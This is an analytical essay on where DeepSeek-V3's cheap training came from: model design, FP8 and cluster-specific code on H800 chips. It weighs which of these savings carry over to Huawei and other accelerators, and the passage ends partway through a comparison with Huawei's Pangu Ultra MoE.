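# Whether DeepSeek's cheap training carries over to other chips, and what that means for Nvidia's lead

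## The claim, and what is needed to test it

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that performed about as well on standard tests as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of that year's leading models from the US companies OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that this figure covers only the final training and excludes earlier research and trial runs.

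The low figure raised two questions. Can developers get the same saving on chips from Huawei, AMD, Google or Amazon? And does it weaken Nvidia, which lost more than $600 billion of its market value on a single day in January 2025? If the saving comes mostly from the model's design, developers can get it on any chipmaker's hardware. If it comes mostly from code that DeepSeek wrote for Nvidia hardware, developers who want it have one more reason to stay with Nvidia. Either way, cheaper training could reduce the number of chips each developer buys, or it could bring in developers who could not afford to train large models before.

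### The layers between a model and a chip

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia and AMD call theirs GPUs, Huawei calls its own NPUs, and Google calls its own TPUs. Several layers of software lie between the model and the accelerator, and a developer who changes chips keeps some layers and replaces others.

| Layer | What it does | DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia chips | Counterpart on Huawei chips |
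|---|---|---|---|
| Model design | Fixes which calculations the model makes | Mixture of experts | The same |
| Training framework | Turns the design into operations and spreads them over many chips | HAI-LLM, DeepSeek's own | PyTorch with an adapter, or Huawei's MindSpore |
| Kernels | Small programs that each run one operation | CUDA kernels, some with PTX instructions | AscendC kernels |
| Platform | Supplies the language, compiler and libraries for kernels | CUDA | CANN |
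| Chip | Does the arithmetic | H800 | Ascend |
| Network | Moves data between chips | NVLink within a server, InfiniBand between servers | Huawei's own links |

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, and it works only on Nvidia GPUs. Programmers who want more control than CUDA gives them use PTX, the lower-level instruction language beneath it. McMahon points out in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* that many machine-learning developers no longer write CUDA themselves but write Python in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls CUDA in the background. Huawei therefore supplies an adapter, torch_npu, that connects PyTorch to its own platform, CANN. AMD's equivalent platform is ROCm.

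Switching from Nvidia to another chip takes little work in principle for a developer who uses only standard operations. It takes much more for one who has written special kernels, as DeepSeek had in large numbers, because those kernels have to be rewritten and Nvidia's tuned libraries replaced with less mature ones, where any exist. Investors call this kind of advantage a moat. Nvidia's combines a software lead, from CUDA and the people who know it, with a hardware lead, from faster chips and links.

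### One matrix multiplication, written again

Most of the computation in training a language model is matrix multiplication. A layer multiplies a matrix X, which has one row for each token (a word or a piece of a word), by a matrix W of the layer's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In PyTorch this is one line, `Y = X @ W`, which is the same on every chip.

The kernel beneath it does not. The matrices are far too big for the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, so the kernel cuts them into tiles, copies the tiles in, multiplies them, adds up the partial results and copies the sums out. The best tile size and copying order depend on the chip. *MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how much three makes of accelerator differ. An Nvidia GPU runs thousands of operations in parallel and has special units, called Tensor Cores, for matrix products. Google's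 TPU has thousands of multiplying units connected directly to one another, so intermediate results can pass between them without going to memory. Huawei's NPU has separate control, vector and matrix units that work at the same time.

Wen and colleagues also show the same simple operation, adding two lists of numbers, in each platform's kernel language. In CUDA, each thread works out its own position in the list and adds one pair. In Pallas, Google's kernel language, the addition is one line of Python and the compiler handles the rest. In AscendC, which is for Huawei chips, the programmer writes three stages, which copy the data in, add it and copy the result out, with queues between them.

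Number formats widen the gap. BF16 stores a number in 16 bits and FP8 in eight. Halving the bits halves the memory needed and in theory lets a chip do twice as many operations per second, but it makes the numbers less precise. The FP8 numbers DeepSeek used have only three bits for the fraction. Each entry of Y is a sum of thousands of products, and with FP8 inputs the H800's Tensor Cores keep only about 14 bits of the running sum. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, DeepSeek measured errors of up to nearly 2%. Its kernel therefore moves the running sum, after every 128 products, to the chip's general arithmetic units, which add in 32 bits. This step wastes time on a chip that adds more precisely, and the kernel is useless on a chip without FP8 arithmetic.

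Developers who stay with one vendor still have to do this work. *JAXBench* (2026), a set of tests for TPU kernels, notes that each new model design, number format and hardware revision needs new low-level code.

### Mixture of experts and the traffic it causes

In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, most layers have many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few it scores highest. V3's router picks eight of the 256 experts in each MoE layer for each token, and one further expert handles every token. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the training work at about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.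 This reduction comes from using fewer parameters per token, so it does not depend on who made the chip.

What does depend on the hardware is the price of spreading such a model out. No single accelerator can hold 671 billion parameters, so developers divide the work, and they have several ways to do it. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026), a set of teaching slides, distinguishes them by what they split:

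- Data parallelism splits the batch. Every chip holds the whole model and sees different text.
- Tensor parallelism splits single matrices. The chips have to exchange results inside every layer, so it needs very fast links.
- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips and passes small batches along them.
- Sequence parallelism splits a long text.
- Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips.

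DeepSeek divided V3 into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, with data parallelism on top. Expert parallelism requires a heavy exchange of data, called all-to-all, in which every chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the right experts and then collects the results. In V3 this traffic takes about as long as the calculations, so DeepSeek found a way to do both at once. A chip with fast arithmetic and slow links is therefore a poor fit for an MoE model, and Nvidia had deliberately slowed the links on the H800.

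### Why DeepSeek used the H800

The H800 exists because of US export rules. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded both a threshold for processing power and a threshold for the speed of their links to other chips. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to develop a chip that stayed under one of them, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They had not realised that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Nvidia blew fuses on its A100 to slow the links and sold the result as the A800. The H800, a version of the newer H100, took some redesign. Washington closed this loophole in October 2023, after about a year of legal sales.

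The H800 does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, but Nvidia cut its NVLink bandwidth, the rate at which chips in one server exchange data, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek adapted by avoiding tensor parallelism in training and by limiting the router so that each token goes to experts in at most four of the eight servers. The routing limit is part of the model's design, but DeepSeek chose it to suit a particular network, so "design" and "code for Nvidia hardware" are not fully separate. CSIS, following the analyst Ben Thompson, treats the close fit between V3 and slow links as strong evidence that DeepSeek trained on H800s, as it said, and not on H100s, which it could not have bought legally.

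### Counting the work, and the share of a chip that does it

To compare training runs on different chips one needs a measure of the work that does not depend on the chip. The usual estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

FLOPs are floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the factor of six from one matrix multiplication. For each token, each parameter in W takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training then runs backwards through the model to work out how to change the parameters. This adds four operations, because it takes two more products of the same size, one for the effect of W on the error and one for the effect of X. In an MoE model, only the active parameters count. For V3, the estimate is 6 × 37 billion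 × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is somewhat low, at 222 billion operations per token against the 250 billion that Zhao and colleagues count, mainly because it omits attention, in which the model compares tokens with one another.

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into these calculations:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOPs per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOPs per second of one chip)

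DeepSeek's cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 per second on each H800 chip. Each token took 250 billion operations, so each chip did 385 trillion useful operations per second. The chip's peak for 16-bit numbers is about 989 trillion per second, so the MFU was 38.9%. The rest went unused, for instance while chips waited for data or parts of them handled network traffic.

MFU figures are often hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues give both 43.7% and 38.9% for the same run. The higher figure counts comparisons between all pairs of tokens, including the half in which a token would look ahead to later ones, which the model never uses. The choice of which peak speed to divide by matters much more. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8 but divided by the H800's BF16 peak, which is half its FP8 peak. Against the FP8 peak, the 38.9% would be about 19.5%.

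Comparing MFU across number formats can be badly misleading, even on identical chips. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that 128 H100s training a dense model the size of GPT-3 reached an MFU of 54% in BF16 and 39.5% in FP8. Because the chip's peak throughput is twice as high in FP8, the FP8 run processed about 46% more tokens per second despite its lower MFU. It also used less energy, 2.46 joules per token against 3.63. MFU also depends on software. In the same tests, a year of improvements to Nvidia's software had raised the BF16 figure from 34% to 54%.

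Published papers follow no common rule for calculating MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) divides by the peak for whichever number format the run used, while *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) uses the BF16 peak. For runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) counts only the half of the attention computation that the model needs, and uses a peak of about 353 trillion operations per second, back-calculated from training logs. Comparing MFU figures between vendors is close to meaningless unless each figure comes with its counting rule and peak.

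### Three meanings of "generalises"

The weakest version of the claim that DeepSeek's method generalises to other chips is that its model design works on them. A developer could show this by training a good large MoE model on, say, AMD chips. The design's popularity alone doesn't prove it. For example, the US company Reflection built a model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, but its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that the reinforcement learning used about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs.

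A stricter reading is that the same code runs on other chips. DeepSeek has published its FP8 matrix kernels and all-to-all software, so engineers at Huawei or AMD can reuse the ideas, but they have to rewrite the parts that rely on Tensor Cores, PTX or NVLink. PyTorch code at the top of the stack may well run on a new chip within days but run slowly, so a port that is useful for training has to be fast as well as correct.

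The strictest reading is that a developer reaches the same cost on other chips. Here the quantities above come together:

cost = training FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOPs per second of one chip × MFU) × rent of one chip per second

A chip with a high MFU can still be slow if its peak is low. A hypothetical chip with a BF16 peak of 400 trillion operations per second and an MFU of 50% would have a higher MFU than DeepSeek achieved, but it would do only 200 trillion useful operations per second, compared with 385 trillion for each of DeepSeek's H800s. To match V3's cost, it would have to rent for about $1.04 an hour.

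## DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia H800 chips: where the savings came from

Under the cost formula, a developer can train more cheaply by using fewer operations, getting more operations per second from each chip, or paying a lower rent. DeepSeek assumed the rent in its figure, so the savings must come from the first two. The model's design determines the number of operations. The FP8 number format and the code written for DeepSeek's own cluster raise the number of operations per second, and these are the savings that may not carry over to other chips.

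### What the $5.6 million covers

Pre-training, the first stage of training on 14.8 trillion tokens of general text, took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million chip-hours. The 2,048 chips finished it in less than two months. Training the model to handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a chat assistant, took only 5,000. At $2 an hour, the three stages come to $5.328 million, $238,000 and $10,000.

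The numbers fit together. At 250 billion operations per token, 14.8 trillion tokens need 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and so

3.7 × 10²⁴ operations ÷ (2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 386 trillion operations per second on each chip

This matches the 385 trillion that Zhao and colleagues measured on the running cluster. Both numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement rules out little more than a careless error. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), by Nvidia engineers, provides an outside check. It reports that the same model design processed 1,412 tokens per second per chip on 1,024 H100s, 8% fewer than DeepSeek's 1,540. At that speed, V3's pre-training would have taken 2.9 million chip-hours and cost $5.8 million. Nvidia's test was easier than real training on H800s, because it forced every expert to receive an equal share of tokens and because the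 H100 has faster links. Even so, DeepSeek's figure is plausible for what it covers.

The reported training cost excludes salaries and the price of the cluster, as well as earlier research and test runs. Some of the missing cost can be roughly estimated. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes three pairs of comparison runs on test models with about 230 billion parameters, over roughly 900, 578 and 540 billion tokens. If each token took 155 billion operations, the count that Zhao and colleagues give for DeepSeek's similar earlier model V2, these six runs used about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, a sixth of V3's pre-training. DeepSeek must have made many other runs that it did not describe. The reasoning examples for post-training came from an internal version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, and the cost table does not include training that model. Zhao and colleagues also give an estimate of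 about $9 million for a network connecting 2,048 chips, which is more than the entire reported training cost and does not include the chips.

DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved state during the final run, so the hidden costs don't include failed stretches of that run. The $5.6 million is the price of repeating one successful run on rented chips, with the method already worked out. It greatly understates what DeepSeek spent, but it is the right figure for comparing chips because it covers only the run itself.

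### Model design: fewer operations on any chip

The largest saving comes from the mixture of experts, though its size depends on which dense model is used for comparison. The table uses operation counts from Zhao and colleagues and test scores from DeepSeek's technical report. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects, and MATH is a set of competition problems. The costs assume training on 14.8 trillion tokens at V3's speed of 385 trillion useful operations per second.

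| Model | Active parameters | Operations per token | Pre-training cost at V3's speed | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 250 billion | $5.3 million | 87.1 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba, dense) | 72 billion | 394 billion | $8.4 million | 85.0 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, dense) | 405 billion | 2,448 billion | $52 million | 84.4 | 49.0 |

V3 needs nearly ten times fewer operations per token than Llama, and 1.6 times fewer than Qwen. Qwen's model matched or beat Llama's on both tests with a sixth of the operations per token, so the tenfold saving is partly due to comparing V3 with a compute-heavy model. V3 beat both, but the three companies trained on different text, so we can't tell from these scores how much of its lead comes from its experts and how much from its data. Separating the two would require a dense model trained on V3's data, and DeepSeek's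 reports don't include one.

A mixture of experts also uses a chip less efficiently than a dense model does. All the experts must be held in memory even though each token uses few of them, and each expert gets a small batch. Nvidia's engineers found that V3's experts receive about 128 tokens at a time, but Tensor Cores need thousands to reach full speed. Matrix multiplications took about 70% of the running time in Llama 3.1 405B but less than half in V3. The rest went to routing, copying and other small operations. As a rough guide to the difference, at the 54% utilisation Patel and Nishball give for a dense model on 128 H100s, the Llama-sized model in the table would cost about $38 million instead of $52 million, and the Qwen-sized one about $6 million, little more than V3.

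Experts save time only if they share the work evenly. Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts, and the chips that hold them work while the others sit idle. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use added to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number the router adds to the expert's score when it picks experts. After each training step, the software lowered the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raised that of every underloaded one by the same amount. The bias affects which experts the router picks, but not how much each expert's output counts.

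DeepSeek tested this on a model with 229 billion parameters, trained on 578 billion tokens. The change raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 70.7 to 74.5, though MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.2. In a smaller experiment on models with one billion parameters, the loss (the measure of prediction error) was 2.258 with a penalty for imbalance within each text, and 2.253 with either the bias or a penalty for imbalance across the whole batch. This suggests that the gain comes from letting a single text use the experts unevenly, for instance when it is all mathematics. V3 itself keeps a very small penalty on each text to prevent extreme imbalance, and neither the bias nor the penalty depends on the chip.

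The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report also tests multi-token prediction, in which a small extra module learns to predict the token after next. On a test model of the same size, it raised the score on the programming test HumanEval from 44.5 to 53.7, while the MMLU score fell by about a point. The module adds work in training, but DeepSeek can discard it afterwards. The method improves what the model learns from each token, again on any chip.

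Latent attention, which people also often credit for V3's low cost, saves much more in use than in training. When a model generates text, it stores two vectors for every earlier token, a key and a value, and uses them to relate each new token to the old ones. V3 has 128 attention heads, which make these comparisons in parallel. With ordinary attention, each head would store 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, or 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek trained the model to compress these into 512 numbers, plus 64 for the token's position. At two bytes each over 61 layers, this comes to 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. In training, the compression mainly saves memory, because DeepSeek recomputes the long vectors from the short ones during the backward pass instead of storing them. It probably does little to explain why training cost only $5.6 million,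 though DeepSeek published no test of that.

### FP8: half the bits, much less than half the time

The difficulty with FP8 is keeping the numbers accurate. The largest number in DeepSeek's format is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. Software therefore divides a group of numbers by a common scale, chosen so that the largest becomes 448, and multiplies the scale back in later. If a whole matrix shares one scale and its largest entry is 448, every entry below about 0.001 becomes zero. Outliers, entries much larger than the rest, are common in language models.

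DeepSeek therefore used many small groups, each with its own scale. Activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, get one scale for every 128 numbers of a token, and parameters get one for every block of 128 by 128. An outlier can then harm only the numbers in its own group. The Tensor Cores of Hopper, the chip generation of the H100 and H800, cannot apply so many scales. DeepSeek's kernel periodically moves the running sum to the general arithmetic units, which Nvidia calls CUDA cores, to keep it accurate, and it applies the scales there each time. Two groups of threads take turns to hide the delay, one multiplying while the other adds up.

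DeepSeek kept the more sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits, including attention, the router and the master copy of the parameters. It compared FP8 with BF16 by training two models in each format, one with 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 230 billion on about 0.9 trillion. The loss in FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16, which is within the random variation between runs. The fine grouping proved necessary, because when DeepSeek used blocks of 128 by 128 for the activation gradients as well (the signals that run backwards through the model), training of a 16-billion-parameter model broke down over a run of about 300 billion tokens.

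These tests are about accuracy. DeepSeek never published how much faster FP8 made V3's training, but others have measured it on the same or similar models:

- Nvidia's engineers put the gain at 10% to 25% for large MoE models. On GB200 chips, a later generation, V3's design processed 4,020 tokens per second per chip in FP8 and 3,298 in BF16, a gain of 22%.
- In *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025), FP8 cut the training time of Qwen2.5 models by 7% to 22%.
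- Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *FP8-Flow-MoE*, trained V3's design on 256 Hopper chips. Nvidia's standard FP8 software changed the speed by between −4% and +3%.

The last result looks odd because FP8 doubles the arithmetic rate. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the time spent converting between number formats. They count up to 12 conversions in one forward and backward pass through an MoE layer built as DeepSeek describes. Their own version needs two, and it ran 6% to 16% faster than BF16. They switched off the overlap of communication with computation, so their numbers may not match a fully tuned run. Together, the measurements suggest that FP8 sped up V3's training by between 0% and 25%, most likely by 10% to 20%.

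FP8 also helped indirectly by halving the memory needed for many stored activations. Nvidia's engineers found on the H100 that this freed the space needed to overlap communication with computation. FP8 halves the data sent from chips to experts too, although DeepSeek sends the results back in BF16 to preserve accuracy.

Scaling small groups of values separately makes sense on any chip that has FP8 arithmetic. Moving intermediate results to the CUDA cores, however, makes up for a weakness of Hopper. DeepSeek calls this step a compromise and asks chipmakers to remove the need for it. Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to Hopper, already applies scales to small groups inside its Tensor Cores.

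### DualPipe and the network of the H800

The third source of savings is code that DeepSeek tailored to one cluster. Within a server, NVLink carries about 160 gigabytes per second in practice, while each chip's InfiniBand connection to other servers carries 50. Each layer's experts are spread across eight servers, so most tokens have to travel over the slower InfiniBand connections.

A rough calculation for one layer puts communication time and computing time at the same order of magnitude. A token's vector has 7,168 numbers. DeepSeek sends it out in FP8, at one byte per number, and collects the result in BF16, at two. Each server the token visits therefore adds about 21.5 kilobytes of traffic, and four servers add 86 kilobytes, which take 1.7 microseconds over InfiniBand. The forward pass accounts for a third of the 250 billion operations per token, or about 1.4 billion for each of the 61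 layers. Those operations take 1.4 microseconds at the H800's BF16 peak and 3.6 at V3's average rate. This is in line with DeepSeek's own ratio of about 1:1, so chips that finished communicating before they computed would spend up to half their time waiting.

DualPipe is DeepSeek's schedule for computing and communicating at the same time, which pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another. It splits each pass into computing attention, sending tokens to experts, running the experts, and collecting their results, then arranges these steps so that the GPUs compute for one batch while communicating for the other. The backward pass also produces two kinds of gradients for each layer. The preceding layer's backward pass depends on the input gradients, but the parameter gradients can wait, so DualPipe uses that work to fill gaps in the schedule.

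The schedule also shortens the idle time that comes with any pipeline. At the start and end of each training step, some of V3's 16 stages have nothing to do. Engineers call these gaps bubbles. Let F be the time of a forward pass, B that of a full backward pass, W the part of B that goes into parameter gradients, and F&B the time of an overlapped pair. With p stages, the bubbles are:

| Schedule | Idle time | With p = 16, F = 1, B = 2, W = 1, F&B = 3 |
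|---|---|---|
| 1F1B, the usual schedule | (p − 1)(F + B) | 45 |
| ZB1P, an earlier improvement | (p − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 15 |
| DualPipe | (p/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 14 |

With the illustrative round numbers in the last column, DualPipe has about a third of the idle time of the usual schedule but only slightly less than ZB1P. Its main advantage over ZB1P is that it hides communication behind computation. It requires a second copy of the parameters on the chips, which DeepSeek had room for because it had spread the experts so widely that each chip held only a few. Zhao and colleagues measured one training step of V3 at 19.9 seconds. The chips spent 14 of these in the phase where forward and backward passes overlap, and about 2 in bubbles.

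Communication can be hidden behind computation only if it takes no longer, so DeepSeek limited the router to four servers per token. When a token needs several experts in the same server, the software sends one copy over InfiniBand and passes it on through NVLink. InfiniBand traffic therefore depends on the number of servers, not the number of experts. Without a limit, the eight experts could be in eight different servers, and the 1.7 microseconds would double. If the router picked experts at random, a token would visit 5.3 servers on average, so the limit cuts typical traffic by at least a quarter. Because NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, a token can use 3.2 experts in each server before NVLink becomes the bottleneck. By this estimate, V3 could have used up to 13 experts per token without increasing communication time. Zhao and colleagues list the routing limit among the techniques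 that DeepSeek tested for harm to the model's accuracy, but they report no result for it.

Moving the tokens also takes up part of the chip. An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, blocks that each have their own arithmetic units, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them to send, forward and receive tokens. The Tensor Cores in those 20 blocks sit idle while they do this. Nvidia's engineers found that the same reservation on the H100 made matrix multiplications about 20% less efficient. DeepSeek asks chipmakers to build a separate processor for this work, which would make this part of its code unnecessary.

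Developers can use the memory-saving techniques in the technical report on any accelerator. DeepSeek recalculated intermediate results that took little compute instead of storing them, kept part of the optimiser's data in BF16, and held a running average of the parameters in the servers' ordinary memory. These savings allowed it to avoid tensor parallelism.

### Did DeepSeek bypass CUDA?

The DeepSeek-V3 technical report describes using custom PTX instructions in the kernels that send tokens to the experts and collect the results. These instructions, along with a tuned size for the pieces of data sent, reduced the use of the L2 cache, a fast memory that all blocks of the chip share, so that communication interfered less with computation. This is a much smaller change than the common claim that DeepSeek bypassed CUDA by programming Nvidia's chips in PTX, and so showed that Nvidia's software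 is dispensable.

PTX is part of Nvidia's platform, and code written in it is harder to port than ordinary CUDA code. If anything, DeepSeek's PTX code is evidence of Nvidia's software lead, since DeepSeek reached its low cost partly by using features that no other chip has. DeepSeek also kept using CUDA afterwards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on V3's successor, describes the new kernel DeepSeek published for MoE layers as "CUDA-based".

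### How much each part saved

Nobody has published full-scale runs of V3 with its techniques switched off one at a time. Zhao and colleagues explain that such runs would have been too expensive. DeepSeek instead tried each technique on small models, tuned it briefly on larger ones, and combined them all in the final run. The published comparisons measure how FP8, load balancing and multi-token prediction affect the model's quality, but not how FP8, DualPipe, the routing limit or the PTX code affect training speed. The estimate below is based on the measurements above and a few more by Nvidia.

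One saving came from the cluster code. Nvidia's engineers found that all-to-all communication took nearly 50% of V3's step time on H100s with standard software, 30% to 40% with the kernels that DeepSeek has published, and less than 5% once they overlapped it with computation. Overlap also slows the matrix multiplications by about 20%, because of the reserved blocks. If a step takes 100 seconds without overlap, with 30 spent on communication and 70 on computation, and matrix multiplications make up half of the computation, then overlap lengthens the computation to 77 seconds. With communication at 5% of the total, the step takes 81 seconds, so training runs 1.2 times as fast. If communication takes 50 of the original 100 seconds instead, the step drops to 58 seconds and training runs 1.7 times as fast.

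V3's pre-training would have cost between 0% and 25% more without FP8. Without both FP8 and the cluster code, it would have cost between $6.6 million and $11.5 million instead of $5.3 million.

| Source of the saving | Estimated effect | Basis | What another chip needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model design, mainly the mixture of experts | 1.6 to 10 times fewer operations than a dense model | Operation counts; no dense model trained on the same data | Enough memory, and links fast enough for the experts |
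| FP8 | 1 to 1.25 times the speed | Measurements by others; DeepSeek tested only accuracy | FP8 arithmetic and new kernels |
| DualPipe, communication kernels, routing limit | 1.2 to 1.7 times the speed | Nvidia's measurements on H100s | New code for its own network |

Compared with Llama 3.1 405B, V3 saved about $47 million. The design alone accounts for $41 million to $46 million of that, or roughly 90%, so on this comparison most of the saving is available to developers on any chip. Qwen2.5 72B, however, would cost $8.4 million to train at V3's speed. A version of V3 without FP8 and the cluster code might cost more or less than that, so whether V3 saves anything over Qwen depends on the code.

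The effects are also not independent. The mixture of experts lowers the operation count but creates all-to-all traffic between chips, which a dense model doesn't have. DualPipe and its kernels keep that traffic from cancelling the savings, but they don't make V3 cheaper than a dense model on their own. A developer using another chip gets the lower operation count immediately but has to solve the traffic problem again, and how hard that is depends on the links between the chips.

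### How long the tuning lasted

Nvidia's newer hardware has made part of DeepSeek's code unnecessary. In the GB200 system that Nvidia's engineers tested, NVLink connects 72 chips, compared with eight in an H800 server. All 64 chips that share a layer's experts fit inside one such group, so no token has to cross the slower network. Sending out the tokens took 0.9 milliseconds with standard software, compared with 9.2 on H100s. The engineers left out the overlap and still processed nearly three times as many tokens per chip. The main bottleneck was now the CPU in each server, which could not start kernels fast enough, so the engineers recorded sequences of kernels in advance and replayed them.

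DeepSeek also revised its own design in V4, released in 2026. The larger of V4's two versions has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. V4 keeps the mixture of experts, bias-based load balancing and multi-token prediction, but replaces latent attention with a method better suited to very long texts. DeepSeek also adjusted DualPipe to carry more data between pipeline stages. It removed the limit on how many servers a token may visit and, to keep training efficient, redesigned how it divides the model among chips.

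The shape of the new experts may be one reason DeepSeek could drop the routing limit after less than two years. According to a formula in the V4 report, the arithmetic an expert does per byte of traffic is proportional to its inner width. That width grew from 2,048 in V3 to 3,072 in the larger V4 model, which raises the arithmetic from 4,096 to 6,144 operations per byte. Each token also goes to six chosen experts, down from eight. DeepSeek found that communication within an MoE layer now takes less time than computation, so a single kernel can hide the communication behind the computation in the same layer.

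## Pangu Ultra MoE and LongCat-2.0: large models trained from scratch on Chinese chips

DeepSeek tailored V3 to the slow links between H800 chips. Huawei similarly tailored Pangu Ultra MoE to its own Ascend chips. The model, which Huawei described in May 2025, has 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active for each token. In June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Both companies trained from scratch instead of starting with a model already trained on Nvidia chips.

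### The Ascend chip

The Ascend 910B, the chip Pangu was trained on, has cube cores for matrix products and vector cores for element-by-element work, such as scaling numbers or applying an activation function. A cube core multiplies two 16-by-16 blocks of numbers in each operation, which takes 4,096 multiplications. When a computation needs both kinds of core, data has to move between them.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) explains how this affects the shape of a model. Huawei's engineers chose matrix sizes that are multiples of 256, so that the matrices still divide evenly into blocks of 16 after the software splits them over several chips. They also preferred wide models, because the Ascend can do a lot of arithmetic relative to its memory and network bandwidth. Doubling a layer's width doubles the data each token carries, but a matrix that doubles on both sides needs four times as many multiplications,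 so the cube cores have more to do for every byte that arrives.

FP8 training, one of DeepSeek's savings, was not an option. Even the later Ascend 910C lacks native FP8 arithmetic, which Huawei added in its 950 series, according to Cunningham (2026) in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

### Comparing 10,000 designs without training them

Huawei first used small models to design the MoE layers. It compared models that each had about 20 billion parameters in total and used the same number of them per token. The model with 256 experts learned clearly better than those with 64 or 128, but increasing the number to 512 added little. Including one shared expert that handles every token also helped slightly.

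The engineers aimed for roughly 700 billion parameters in the full model and varied the number of layers, the width, the number of experts and other sizes. Ruling out unpromising ranges left about 10,000 combinations. Training even a few of them would have cost too much, so the engineers wrote a simulator. It starts with the time single operations take on the Ascend, adds the time for moving data through memory and between chips, and subtracts the time saved by doing these things at once. For each design, it tries different ways of dividing the work over the cluster and predicts how many tokens per second the fastest would process.

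Huawei checked the simulator against two real runs:

| Run | Measured time for one forward and backward pass | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Test model with 4.2 billion parameters, 128 chips | 3.40 seconds | 3.03 seconds |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, about 6,000 chips | 17.20 seconds | 15.49 seconds |

Both predictions were about 10% too short, because the simulator assumes perfectly even work and perfect overlap. Huawei argues that this matters little, since an error that favours all designs equally doesn't change their ranking. That is plausible for large gaps, but some of the best designs differed by only about 4%, and two runs aren't enough to show that the error is equally large for all of them. Huawei also ran the second check after it had chosen the design.

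The winner had 61 layers, a width of 7,680 and 256 experts per layer. V3 has the same number of layers and experts but a width of 7,168, and that combination was also among the simulator's best eight. This is good evidence that V3's design suits the Ascend, but weaker evidence that two companies arrived at the same optimum independently, because Huawei had studied V3 before it drew up the search. Like V3, all eight finalists had latent attention with 128 heads, eight chosen experts per token, one shared expert and experts with an inner width of 2,048. The simulator also ranked designs only by speed, in training and in use, and could not predict how well a model would learn.

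One reason for the 61 layers is specific to the pipeline. Huawei used 16 pipeline stages and gave each chip two short pieces of the model instead of one long piece. This makes 32 pieces with room for about two layers each. Thirty of them hold two layers, one holds a single layer and the module for multi-token prediction, and the last holds the output calculation, which takes as long as one and a half layers. Shorter pieces shrink the pipeline's bubbles:

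idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (v × m + p − 1)

Here p is the number of stages, v the number of pieces per chip and m the number of small batches in a step. With 16 stages and 64 small batches, the idle share is 19.0% for one piece per chip and 10.5% for two, which matches Huawei's reported figures.

### Spreading the model over the chips

Huawei's model resembles DeepSeek's much more than its division of labour does.

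| | DeepSeek-V3 on H800 | Pangu Ultra MoE on Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | None | 8-way |
| Expert parallelism | 64-way | 4-way |
| Chips that share one layer's experts | 64 | 32 |
| Experts per chip in each layer | 4 | 8 |
| Pipeline stages | 16 | 16, with two pieces per chip |

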